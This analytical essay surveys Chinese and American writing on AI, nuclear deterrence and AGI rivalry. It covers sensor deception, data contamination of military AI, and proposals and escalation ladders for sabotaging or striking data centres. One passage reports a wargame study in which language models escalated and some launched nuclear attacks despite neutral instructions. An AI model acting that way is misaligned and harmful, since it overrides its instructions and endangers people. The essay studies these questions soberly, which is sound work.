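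One of their supporting points has also become weaker. They treat the small size of China's arsenal, which they put at 290 warheads, as proof that China is confident its weapons can survive. The arsenal has since more than doubled. By the same reasoning, this growth would mean that Chinese planners have become less confident, though it may have other causes.

It is hard to tell how many Chinese specialists share Jia and Wang's view, because outside surveys repeatedly cite the same 2020 article. Su and Yuan translate three sceptical passages, two from Jia and Wang and a third that repeats some of their sentences almost word for word. Jamestown's survey cites only the 2020 article for its doubts about drone swarms and submarine detection.

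### Hiding from an AI search

AI could also help the country that is trying to hide its nuclear forces. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) summarises a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng for Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy. They argued that the instability AI causes is "not completely unsolvable" at the technical level. A country could build silos that better withstand a first strike. It could also attack or deceive the enemy's detection devices, or use adversarial networks (probably programs that learn to produce fakes other programs cannot spot).

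An author whom Su and Yuan translate describes some of this deception, but as a danger to whoever relies on the AI. Opponents will hide their mobile launchers or change the launchers' design. They may also "contaminate" (污染) the search system's training data so that it misclassifies objects. Such systems learn what a launcher looks like from examples, so if the examples are misleading or the real launchers no longer resemble them, the system may miss its targets without anyone noticing.

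Qi gives civilian cases of the same weakness. Small changes to an image have tricked Google's image recognition, and specially designed glasses can confuse most face recognition systems. He also describes overfitting, in which a program matches its training examples so closely that it performs poorly on anything new. When an opponent departs from past behaviour, such a program has no suitable examples to learn from. This could matter a good deal for mobile missiles, because an American system would have learned mostly from peacetime patrols and exercises, and Chinese crews might behave quite differently in a nuclear crisis.

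Even imperfect decoys would help, as empty silos do, by making an attacker use weapons on false targets. But an attacker can compare images with radar returns and intercepted signals, and a decoy that fools a camera may not fool the other sensors. China would also find it hard to know whether its deception was working, because the United States would not reveal when it had been fooled. Deception might therefore protect the missiles in a war without doing much to reassure China's leaders beforehand.

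Some of the remedies could start a war. If China disabled American satellites in a crisis to protect its launchers, Washington might reasonably think a larger attack had begun. According to Saalman's summary, Chen and Zhu warn that such countermeasures could intensify mutual suspicion and lead to accidental escalation. Like the alarmed camp, they also argue that AI could do harm just by weakening the credibility of retaliation. So the Tsinghua report, though optimistic in places, does not dismiss the threat as Jia and Wang do.

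Defenders of computer networks could use AI too. Chinese analysts in Jamestown's survey expect AI to look for weaknesses without human help, search for breaches and identify intruders who have long been inside a system. Some foresee a race in which each country keeps finding holes in the other's nuclear systems and repairing its own. Analysts writing in the *Journal of Intelligence*, a Chinese periodical, recommended in 2021 that China add spare networks and make the layout of its critical infrastructure harder to predict and map. These measures don't require advanced AI and would help even if the attackers' software proved better than the defenders'.

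### AI in China's own warning and command systems

Chinese authors see uses for AI in the nuclear force itself, and early warning is the most obvious. According to a 2024 American study that Saalman cites, China is thought to be building a layered network of satellites, long-range radars and radars that detect low-flying cruise missiles. Operators may have only minutes to interpret the data. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Chen and Zhu thought better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rival governments distrust each other and have to guess at intentions.

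Chinese writers hope AI will do even more for command. In passages that Su and Yuan translate, they suggest it could compare intelligence from many sources to recognise a nuclear attack sooner, predict where an opponent might deploy its weapons, and simulate both sides' forces and attach a probability to every possible outcome. Scholars in Jamestown's survey imagine AI proposing responses to a commander. One writer whom Su and Yuan translate thinks launchers with more autonomy are technically feasible, and that the obstacles are reliability, legal and moral objections, and the military's lack of trust in them.

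Repairing communications may be the most useful of these ideas for a country worried about a first strike. One passage describes networks that "self-heal" (自愈), which presumably means they reroute messages when an attack destroys part of the system. Such networks would address the problem that Jia and Wang leave out. Rerouting messages also requires much less judgement from the machine than deciding whether an attack has begun, and engineers can test it by switching off parts of a network.

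Warning and decision support are much harder to test because there are no records of a nuclear war, a problem the Chinese authors often raise. Su and Yuan write that data for judging a battlefield are scarce and often lack labels showing which judgement was correct, and that the models are untested in real combat and not reliable enough for practical use. Another author proposes using online war games to generate more examples. Games could supply plenty of data, but a model trained on them would learn how people behave in games rather than in war.

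A government that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating might tolerate a false alarm every few decades, but one that fires on warning could not. A warning program that wrongly reported an attack on one day in every 10,000 would be right on 99.99 per cent of days and still raise a false alarm about once every 27 years. Because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, every alarm the program had raised so far would have been false.

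Some Chinese doubts about AI in general now look dated. Qi wrote in 2021 that AI had no common sense and that all existing systems were built for specific tasks. Systems have since become far more general. But a more capable model would still have no real nuclear attack to learn from, and an enemy could still feed it false signals.

Opaque AI outputs cause problems within a government and between governments. Su and Yuan cite one author who says people are unlikely to believe a system that cannot explain its instructions. Lu Chuanying, the former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, thinks this opacity would make people doubt the system's decisions in an emergency. Yuan also reports a worry that neither country could work out the basis for the other's AI decisions or predict what its systems would do. He cites an article by Zhang Dongdong that Saalman cites for the benefits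 of AI in early warning, so Zhang, like Chen and Zhu, seems to see both benefits and risks.

Ding and Jiang describe the opposite danger, over-trust. Qi goes further and argues that even with a human in the decision loop, the machine would determine what that person "sees, thinks, believes, and decides". Distrust and over-trust could both occur in the same command post, since an officer might reject a strange recommendation on a quiet day but accept it with five minutes left to decide.

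In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman points out that China went back to a broader promise in its November 2025 white paper, of human control over "relevant weapons systems", without naming nuclear ones. Either promise would allow AI to sort the warnings and rank the options before a leader decided, which makes it harder to say what human control would mean.

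Chinese experts who have these concerns may not be on the fringe. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that many Chinese experts had misgivings about using insufficiently trustworthy AI in war. They also worried about China's military data, its high-end sensors and its testing of new systems.

### The dispute over submarines

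The sharpest disagreement about finding China's forces is over submarines. The December 2024 article from the University of International Relations, which raised concerns that China's submarines are fewer and weaker, is probably Yang Zhirui's article on AI in nuclear weapons systems, which Saalman lists with the same date. The claim about numbers is true of the United States, which has 14 missile submarines to China's six, but not of Britain or France, which have four each. The argument about quality is stronger, since a noisy submarine is easier to track.

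Jia and Wang answer that there are too few underwater drones to search the oceans. This argument applies better to American submarines than to Chinese ones, which would probably either stay near home or pass through narrow waters. Drones could watch those areas without searching the open ocean.

The claim that drones are scarce is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Jia and Wang's article. They argue that AI makes uncrewed weapons cheaper and quicker to produce, because engineers can copy a trained system into each new machine. They also describe an American exercise in October 2017 in which floating sensors passed signals to an MQ-9 drone, which relayed them to a ground station. An algorithm there produced a search plan for the drone to follow. Jia and Wang say such a system can patrol for submarines continuously, over a wider area and faster than crewed aircraft. They could still be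 right that it would not find every boat, although there are only six to find.

AI may also help submarines and underwater drones hide. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, described uncrewed craft that use AI to map the seabed, measure currents and temperatures, and adjust their route. It said Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, had learned through millions of simulated encounters to evade defences, for instance by slowing down to make less noise. The claims about Poseidon are hard to verify because the weapon is secret. The general idea that AI can help vessels hide is sound, but better route planning would not make a loud submarine quiet.

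Chinese hopes of tracking American submarines also don't show that China's nuclear forces can survive. Finding the attack submarines that hunt Chinese submarines would help protect China's deterrent, but finding American missile submarines would not. It would also make Washington fear for its own deterrent, as Chinese authors say Beijing does. The study that Yuan quotes on China's new ocean and space sensors refers only to tracking "US submarines", without specifying which type.

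Even a partial American success could be dangerous. Jia and Wang quote a 2019 paper by Zhao Tong and Li Bin, who point out that an underwater drone threatens both China's attack submarines and its missile submarines. Even if the United States were interested only in the attack submarines, China could conclude that its deterrent was in danger and respond with force, which Washington might then treat as a provocation. But the missile submarines carry only about 12 per cent of China's warheads. If the United States could find all six, China would lose an important safeguard but keep most of its force, which is on land.

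### What the doubters and the alarmed agree on

Both camps define strategic stability in much the same way. For Jia and Wang, who take their definition from Li Bin, and for Ding and Jiang, it depends on whether each country could still retaliate after a first strike. So they disagree mainly about what sensors, drones and interceptors can do, and better evidence could in principle settle much of that disagreement.

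Jia and Wang also share the fear of conventional weapons and nuclear forces becoming mixed up. They list this among the remaining risks of AI, along with the possibility that a country losing ground in conventional arms might gamble on its nuclear advantage. They also admit that AI could advance suddenly, and they ask social scientists to keep an open mind. Their confidence, expressed in 2020, applies to the "foreseeable future".

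CSET found that Chinese experts generally consider American AI better than China's, and that many worry about AI's effect on strategic stability whichever country makes the advances. Qi calls much of the talk about revolutionary military AI a myth, but he still worries that AI could help the United States track and target China's nuclear forces. He also thinks that merely believing a rival has this ability can upset the strategic balance.

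There is little open dispute about the final decision to launch. Su and Yuan found a general consensus among Chinese policy experts, academics and some military officers that AI should only assist at the strategic level and that humans should decide. But their sources were unofficial writings, and the consensus does not settle how much of the warning and advice before that decision should come from machines.

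## What Chinese authors write about AGI

Chinese authors have written much less about AGI than about ordinary military AI, and those who discuss it rarely connect it with nuclear forces. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's security centre, covers the two subjects in separate essays. Lu Chuanying's essay on AGI does not mention nuclear weapons. A few pages later, Qi Haotian warns, without mentioning AGI, that better reconnaissance and strike technology could make destroying a rival's second-strike capability "both a possibility and a temptation", and that the weaker country might feel it had to use its weapons or lose them.

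The text that comes closest to joining the two is a newspaper article by two military academics.

### The PLA Daily article

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) appeared on page 7 of PLA Daily on 21 January 2025, in a long-running column on intelligentised warfare (智能化战争), the Chinese military's term for war shaped by AI. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng are both at the College of Joint Operations of China's National Defense University, which trains the military's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and led the design of the first big computer system that the PLA built for war games. The translator of the English version, posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that Rong and Hu use the English letters "AGI" throughout the body of the article. They therefore probably mean human-level AI, which the Chinese term alone would not make clear.

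Rong and Hu begin by disputing the view that AI is only an "enabler". Jia and Wang had put forward this view five years earlier, though Rong and Hu do not name them. Rong and Hu report that many people see today's large models this way, and they grant that cyberweapons, which also raised great hopes, now look somewhat oversold. But they expect AGI to be different because it would react faster and know more than any person and, more importantly, would speed up scientific and technological progress in general.

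That last point is the closest they come to the Western idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist its holder. They go on to describe a narrower military result, fast swarms of autonomous weapons that are strong in attack and difficult to defend against (攻强守难). Their evidence is thin. To show that AI already does more than "enable", they list autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis, decision-making, training and logistics, but most of these look like software helping people do an existing job better, which is what Jia and Wang meant by that word.

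Rong and Hu make the claim about striking first while discussing whether AGI would make war rarer. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, so better intelligence ought to prevent some of them. Rong and Hu partly accept this, but argue that accurate predictions may also make people overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles (铤而走险). They add that because AGI favours the attacker, "the optimal defensive strategy becomes striking first". They expect this to upset the balance between attack and defence and create new security dilemmas, in which one country's precautions frighten another, making war more likely.

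The sentence about striking first gives a reason to doubt that AGI will bring peace, though out of context it could be mistaken for military advice. Rong and Hu may be repeating someone else's reasoning, since the paragraph begins with what "some scholars" argue. They do not say which country would strike, or by what means.

Rong and Hu also never discuss whether AGI could find or destroy an enemy's nuclear missiles, the question that matters most between nuclear powers. A swarm might cripple an army or a fleet, but an enemy whose missiles survived could still retaliate.

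Nuclear deterrence comes up mainly as a comparison. Rong and Hu define an ultimate deterrent as one too powerful for anyone to use, such as mutually assured destruction. They ask whether AGI could become another, and mostly raise doubts. A country that threatened others with AGI-run weapons would have to decide whether the AGI could fire them without permission. They think requiring permission would weaken the threat considerably, presumably because the weapons would have to wait for a person. Letting the AGI fire on its own would leave decisions about life and death to a machine that has no stake in either.

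Rong and Hu illustrate the danger with an experiment in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" from a neutral posture. They attribute the experiment to Cornell University, but the translator traces it to researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme. The researchers found that all five models they tested tended to escalate and that some used nuclear weapons even when told to be neutral.

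Rong and Hu add that nobody has practical experience of AGI in war, which makes it easy to overestimate an adversary's capabilities. Other Chinese authors have a similar worry about American sensors, whose quality Beijing cannot check. The uncertainty would be greater with AGI, since a government can at least estimate how many satellites a rival has and what they can detect.

Only one passage in the article deals with a country that has fallen behind. Rong and Hu write that when the two sides are unequal, the weaker one "may have no opportunity to act at all", and that simulations might settle a war before it began. A Chinese planner who expected to be the weaker side could see this as a reason for desperate action, but Rong and Hu don't draw that conclusion. They go on to ask whether a war without people or bloodshed would still be a war.

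Rong and Hu's recommendations are mild by comparison. They say the PLA should give AGI priority in future operations, study it closely and strengthen oversight. They also want AI kept under human control and aligned with human values. They end by naming two tasks for the coming period: learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an adversary's AGI surprise strike (突袭). The translator explains that 突袭 means a sudden military attack, not an unexpected technical breakthrough, so Rong and Hu fear an attack carried out with AGI. They do not suggest sabotaging or bombing a rival's AGI before it is finished.

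The translator found no public debate after the article appeared. PLA authors writing about AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, buying equipment, and linking command systems to surveillance. Officers may have lost interest in the subject, or they may have continued the discussion in private. The translator warns against assuming that China's top leaders have no strategic thinking on AGI. The warning is fair, but one article in a newspaper column is weak evidence that they do.

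Some civilian discussion of AGI and security is less concerned with war. Fudan University's AI governance centre reviewed a report that presents AGI as a struggle to preserve humanity's ability to direct its own future. The editors were most struck that the report found a limited basis for cooperation between the United States and China despite their rivalry.

### Lu Chuanying's two paths

Lu, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, treats AGI as a problem for government. In the Tsinghua collection he defines it as a system that can learn, reason and adapt across fields, and he thinks it could change economies, societies and the distribution of international power. Nobody knows which technical route leads to AGI, when it will arrive or what it will do to society. Lu argues that companies left to themselves may therefore all commit to the same route, and that they cannot deal with the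 social and political risks. He concludes that the state has to make long exploration affordable and keep its risks under control.

Lu calls the American approach a "model-centric path". In his account, the United States treats AGI as the ultimate goal and relies on a few large companies to reach it, supported by big data centres, research funding and export controls. He thinks this approach is good at producing breakthroughs and setting global standards, but that it depends so much on one technical route that it leaves little room to adjust if that route stalls.

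Lu writes that China is on a "general-purpose infrastructure path", treating AGI as a basic capability to build into the economy, like a power grid, rather than as an endpoint. The government connects computing centres, organises data, opens up places to try out AI and leaves room for several technical approaches. Lu thinks this path is steadier and easier to control, but he admits that coordination takes more effort and that nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come.

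Lu's willingness to accept an unpredictable date for AGI in exchange for stability suggests that he doesn't believe the first country to reach it could disarm the other. He says that neither path is simply better and presents both as rational responses to the same uncertainty. However, he was writing for a collection that grew out of talks between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington, a setting in which a Chinese scholar has good reason to sound calm. The essay is therefore better evidence of how one well-placed academic wants Americans to understand China's policy than of what military planners say to each other.

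Lu also says that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI", but whether that is true depends largely on the translation of one term.

### One term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, in which 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose" and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". The government's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 to set policy up to 2030, contains the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post, translates this as a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrase could equally mean "explore ways of developing general-purpose AI". The first translation would suggest that the government has an interest, however tentative, in machines that match people. Under the second, it might be satisfied with a model that can handle text, images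 and speech instead of just one of them.

Both senses appear on the same page of PLA Daily. Rong and Hu write "AGI" in English. The column's editor, Ye Chaoyang, uses the Chinese characters in an afterword to their article to describe progress from specialised to general-purpose AI. The translator has to decide each time which meaning the writer intended.

Analysts also disagree about the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which promised research on 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) translates the phrase as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories" and says it occurs only once, in passing. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) translates it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and regards it as the start of a national effort. Chan's translation is the more dramatic of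 the two, although Chan doubts that Beijing is racing to AGI.

Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the 2026 phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The 2017 plan used the same Chinese term, so this can be right only if the term meant something else then. Lu's statement that there are no such references is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 plan, which he discusses himself. He may read the term as "general-purpose AI" in both plans. He may also have finished the essay before March, since the latest Chinese policy he mentions dates from January.

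### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (June 2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top. He thought the story of a race served Western companies. According to the translator of the PLA Daily article, he acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. That is a serious gap for research on nuclear weapons, though it does not show that a secret programme exists.

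Chan, then at the research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. He points out that the government does not directly mention AGI in its "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, and that Xi Jinping did not mention AGI at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. Local governments do use the term 通用人工智能, but Chan finds that their documents describe much the same support for computing, data and models as other AI policies.

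One of Chan's examples supports his case less than he suggests. After the term appeared in the official summary of a 2023 Politburo meeting, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran an article explaining it. Chan takes the term there to mean AI that is not limited to one task. But in the passage he quotes, the writer also calls it "strong AI", says it can generalise as people do, and expects it to solve unfamiliar problems creatively, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer, includes evidence for both views. The sceptic notes that the People's Daily article described general-purpose AI as in its "early stages". The believer cites a February 2025 article in which Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote that AI was already moving beyond its weak phase.

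Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, argues that Beijing sees adopting AI and pursuing AGI as two pillars of one strategy, and that observers are wrong to treat them as alternatives. In his account, widespread use brings growth and political support, while frontier research could give China control of general intelligence. His best evidence is institutional. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. Shanghai listed several branches of AGI research in 2025.

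Johnson is less convincing on national policy. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech on AI but says the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for 通用大模型 ("general-purpose large models", the kind behind ordinary chatbots) alongside models for particular industries. Johnson concluded that AGI was now part of the "operating system" of industrial strategy, but the ministry's term does not mean AGI. The PLA Daily translator makes the same objection to much of Johnson's case.

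The March 2026 plan slightly supports Johnson's view. The national government adopted wording close to what the city of Beijing had used three years earlier, so the idea did move up from local policy, but the plan gives it only one short phrase. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's close reading, judges that the government is still focused on applications it can use soon. Trivium suspects that officials do not yet believe larger models are the only way forward and are reluctant to base national strategy on a disputed concept. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), calls the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but thinks their existence is arguably just as telling.

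Leaders of Chinese AI companies talk openly about AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has described AGI as a certainty and a starting point for superintelligence that improves itself. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes how Zhang Peng of Z.ai wants to reach AGI by giving a model, in effect, a body and letting it learn from the results of its actions. An article in American Affairs reports that Chinese advocates of this approach tend to doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. It argues that the most influential Chinese view, in practice and in policy, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

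Chan argues that if Beijing were secretly racing to build AGI, it would have moved faster to import as many advanced American chips as possible, taken over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and stopped firms from giving away their best models. Taking over the data centres would be the most convincing of these signs, because it would be expensive and hard to explain in any other way. The slow chip imports are weaker evidence, because a government that wanted AGI in 15 years might well protect its own chipmakers now.

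The evidence on open models has become more mixed since Chan wrote. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that Chinese laboratory leaders at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 reported no official pressure to close their models. However, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of the most advanced ones.

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, takes a position between Chan's and Johnson's. It considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that the best description is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. Stokes thinks that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community does not treat it as a guiding goal the way Silicon Valley does, and perhaps never will. This fits the evidence better than Chan's or Johnson's tidier account.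 The Chinese state funds some research aimed at AGI, and several large companies want to build it, but there is no sign that the national leadership has organised its policy around building it first.

Whether Chinese leaders think coming second would be a disaster matters more for the nuclear question. Chan finds little of this winner-take-all thinking in China. He quotes Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent, who says Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has shown it works. But Yao was talking about products, and a military planner might worry about what the United States could do in the year or two before China caught up.

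Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, who has frequent contact with government officials, goes further and treats the whole idea as an American delusion. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025, he compares the American hope of a sudden leap to superintelligence with a Daoist's search for immortality. He writes that Americans also imagine a strategic use for it, a "dimension reduction strike" (降维打击), which is a phrase from Liu Cixin's science fiction for an advanced civilisation crushing a less advanced one. But Di suspects that AI will keep approaching superintelligence without reaching it, and he expects the American AI boom to end in a crash. Someone who thinks this way has no reason to bomb American data centres, because he expects the boom to fail on its own.

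Some Americans find this calm puzzling. At a CNAS event in the spring of 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead had not already done more to destabilise relations, since in Xi's place he would find it "nearly intolerable". AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) attributes the calm to Chinese policymakers caring far more about putting AI to use soon than about AGI. That explanation was reasonable in 2025, and the Five-Year Plan largely supports it, but these priorities could change quickly if American systems begin to do things that frighten the PLA.

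### An American proposal to stop a Chinese AGI

In a report published on 27 August 2026, Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect the two countries' power. He thinks a government that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail, so building it would not automatically bring dominance. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at a clear moment that outsiders can observe. If he is right, neither government would know for certain when the other was about to build it.

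Even so, he recommends that Washington hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. At an online event on 3 September he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The options run from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and "kinetic" action, including strikes on the data centres where China trains or runs AGI, which would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. His proposal resembles the thesis that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

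Stokes proposed studying such strikes and did not urge the government to carry them out. He calls them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, in a passage that *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes in French. The headlines dropped much of this caution. The American site Futurism kept the word "consider" in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, but the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *"鲁莽至极"，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that an American think tank had actually proposed attacking Chinese data centres.

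In a widely reprinted article, a Chinese writer cites William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who called it "reckless in the extreme" (鲁莽至极) to hit data centres because of what they might one day be used for. Hartung said this would risk a war between two nuclear powers. The writer adds that technological competition is no reason for war, and that a think tank report is not a decision by the American government, though such talk poisons the atmosphere.

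Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, responded more confidently. The Shanghai broadcaster Kankan News ran his comments under a headline that claimed Americans were talking wildly about attacking Chinese data centres because they were getting anxious. On this view, the proposal is a sign that China is doing well.

The harshest reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the nationalist newspaper Global Times. According to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 愛傳媒, Hu wrote on 5 September that if China's data centres were struck, it should treat the strike as a declaration of war, hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and extend its retaliation to the United States itself. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, which he called its final card (底牌) in any military confrontation. He said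 he did not want war and was making the threat so that no American government would attempt such a strike.

Hu holds no office, and for many years his job was to write provocatively. But he connects AGI to nuclear weapons, which the academics mostly do not. He argues that the nuclear force protects China's AI programme, because the ability to destroy American cities in retaliation can deter the United States from bombing Chinese data centres. Neither he nor the other Chinese commentators in this exchange proposed that China bomb American data centres first to stop the United States from reaching AGI.

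## The prediction that Beijing would escalate rather than fall far behind

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) makes the best-known argument that China might attack American AI projects to avoid falling behind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. They expect that any country aggressively pursuing dominance through such a system would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, but it relies on the threat of wrecking a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after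 an attack.

MAIM is a recommendation as well as a forecast. Its supporters want governments to agree on a ladder of escalating sabotage, to let others verify what their data centres are doing, and to build those centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. Someone could reject all of this advice and still believe the forecast. For China, the forecast depends on five claims:

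1. A large American lead in AGI could cancel China's nuclear deterrent.
2. Chinese leaders would see this coming.
3. They would think defeat worse than the risk of war.
4. They would have a usable way to stop or delay the United States.
5. They would act before the lead closed off that option.

### From hacking to nuclear weapons

"Escalate" covers very different acts in this debate. The clearest list is by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He starts with cyberattacks on data centres and on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Next comes untraceable sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, and then frequent assassinations of leading researchers. Above these he puts conventional missile strikes on data centres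 and the power grid, then tactical nuclear strikes. At the top are nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

Governments already carry out cyberattacks on one another. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that spies and military hackers have a standing duty to watch a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it. A Chinese hack that ruined an American training run would therefore fit MAIM, but it would not show that Beijing preferred risking war to falling behind, because Beijing might not think that a hack carried much risk of war.

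Conventional strikes on the American mainland would be much harder for China than their place on the list suggests. China's bombers cannot reach it, and the intercontinental missiles that Kristensen's team count carry nuclear warheads. If China fitted one with a conventional warhead, American officers tracking it could not reliably tell it from a nuclear-armed missile. Otherwise, China would have to bring shorter-range missiles across the Pacific by ship or submarine. So for targets in Virginia or Texas, escalating to conventional strikes may be very close to escalating to nuclear ones.

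Delaney's list has no separate step for threatening to use nuclear weapons, although a threat would be less drastic than a strike. Such a threat would contradict Beijing's no-first-use pledge, and it would work only if Washington believed that China would risk its own destruction over a computer system that did not yet exist. Hu Xijin instead threatened retaliation for an American attack on Chinese data centres, which is a more believable threat.

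Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the fullest case that China might use force. They think Beijing could judge that a limited attack, possibly with tactical nuclear weapons, would lead only to a limited war. Their evidence for limited nuclear strikes comes from Russian military planners. On China, they say only that its nuclear build-up has cast doubt on its no-first-use policy, citing a report by an American congressional commission. They also admit that Chinese nuclear policy is hard to predict. They call the attack "preemptive", but it would be preventive, since it would come before the dangerous system existed.

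### A lead large enough to disarm China

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent and field new weapons so quickly that rivals never caught up. Their argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon, but they mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, and say such a country might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They also argue that "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI, could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap. This is their answer to the usual objection that American and Chinese AI are only months apart.

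Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. A country that automated its research six months before its rival would complete five years' worth of work in that time at the slower rate and sixty years' worth at the faster one.

Research must still be turned into working weapons, though. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon notes that engineering, production and military exercises all take time, and that AI cannot remove the physical limits on them. Jacob Stokes's CNAS report identifies cost as another obstacle, since a government will use AGI for a task only if it is better value than the alternatives. These delays would give China time to build more missiles or change how it hides them.

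Katzke and Futerman accept much of this. They say superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it caused a very rapid leap in military power and also undermined nuclear retaliation. If the gains came gradually, other countries could keep up. They take the assumption that both conditions will hold from Americans who want to race China to superintelligence, without defending it themselves, and argue that anyone who makes it should also expect the race to risk war. This is a good argument against those Americans, but we can't infer from it whether Chinese leaders share the assumption.

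Other writers doubt that a lead would disarm China. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make anyone confident of a successful disarming strike against well-arranged nuclear forces. Delaney, who gives the escalation argument a fair chance, expects that potentially dozens of warheads would remain available for retaliation even against an early superintelligence. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani expect fear of nuclear reprisal to keep restraining governments, but they told 80,000 Hours that if AI did undermine deterrence, its owner could dominate its rivals, so much of the disagreement is about what AI could technically do.

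The proponents do not use the Chinese articles on "unilateral assured destruction", which would have helped their case. None of the 52 references in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's paper is a Chinese strategic text. Katzke and Futerman write that Chinese strategists want "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each country remaining vulnerable to the other, but their sources for this are two American studies of Chinese thinking.

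### What Beijing would notice

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could not hide a superintelligence project, because foreign analysts could watch its electricity use, construction, supply chains and scientists. Delaney agrees that China has good spies and that American companies probably won't keep them out. He is less sure that Beijing would draw the right conclusions, because espionage can reveal what a system does now but not how it will affect the balance of power. He also thinks that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may be working on something else when the United States builds superintelligence.

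Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security analysts understand the stakes and that "we should assume" their Chinese counterparts are just as alert. They offer no Chinese evidence for this. It is sensible to assume a rival is competent when planning a defence, but competent Chinese analysts might still disagree with American ones about AI. Di Dongsheng, for example, has noticed the American effort and expects it to fail.

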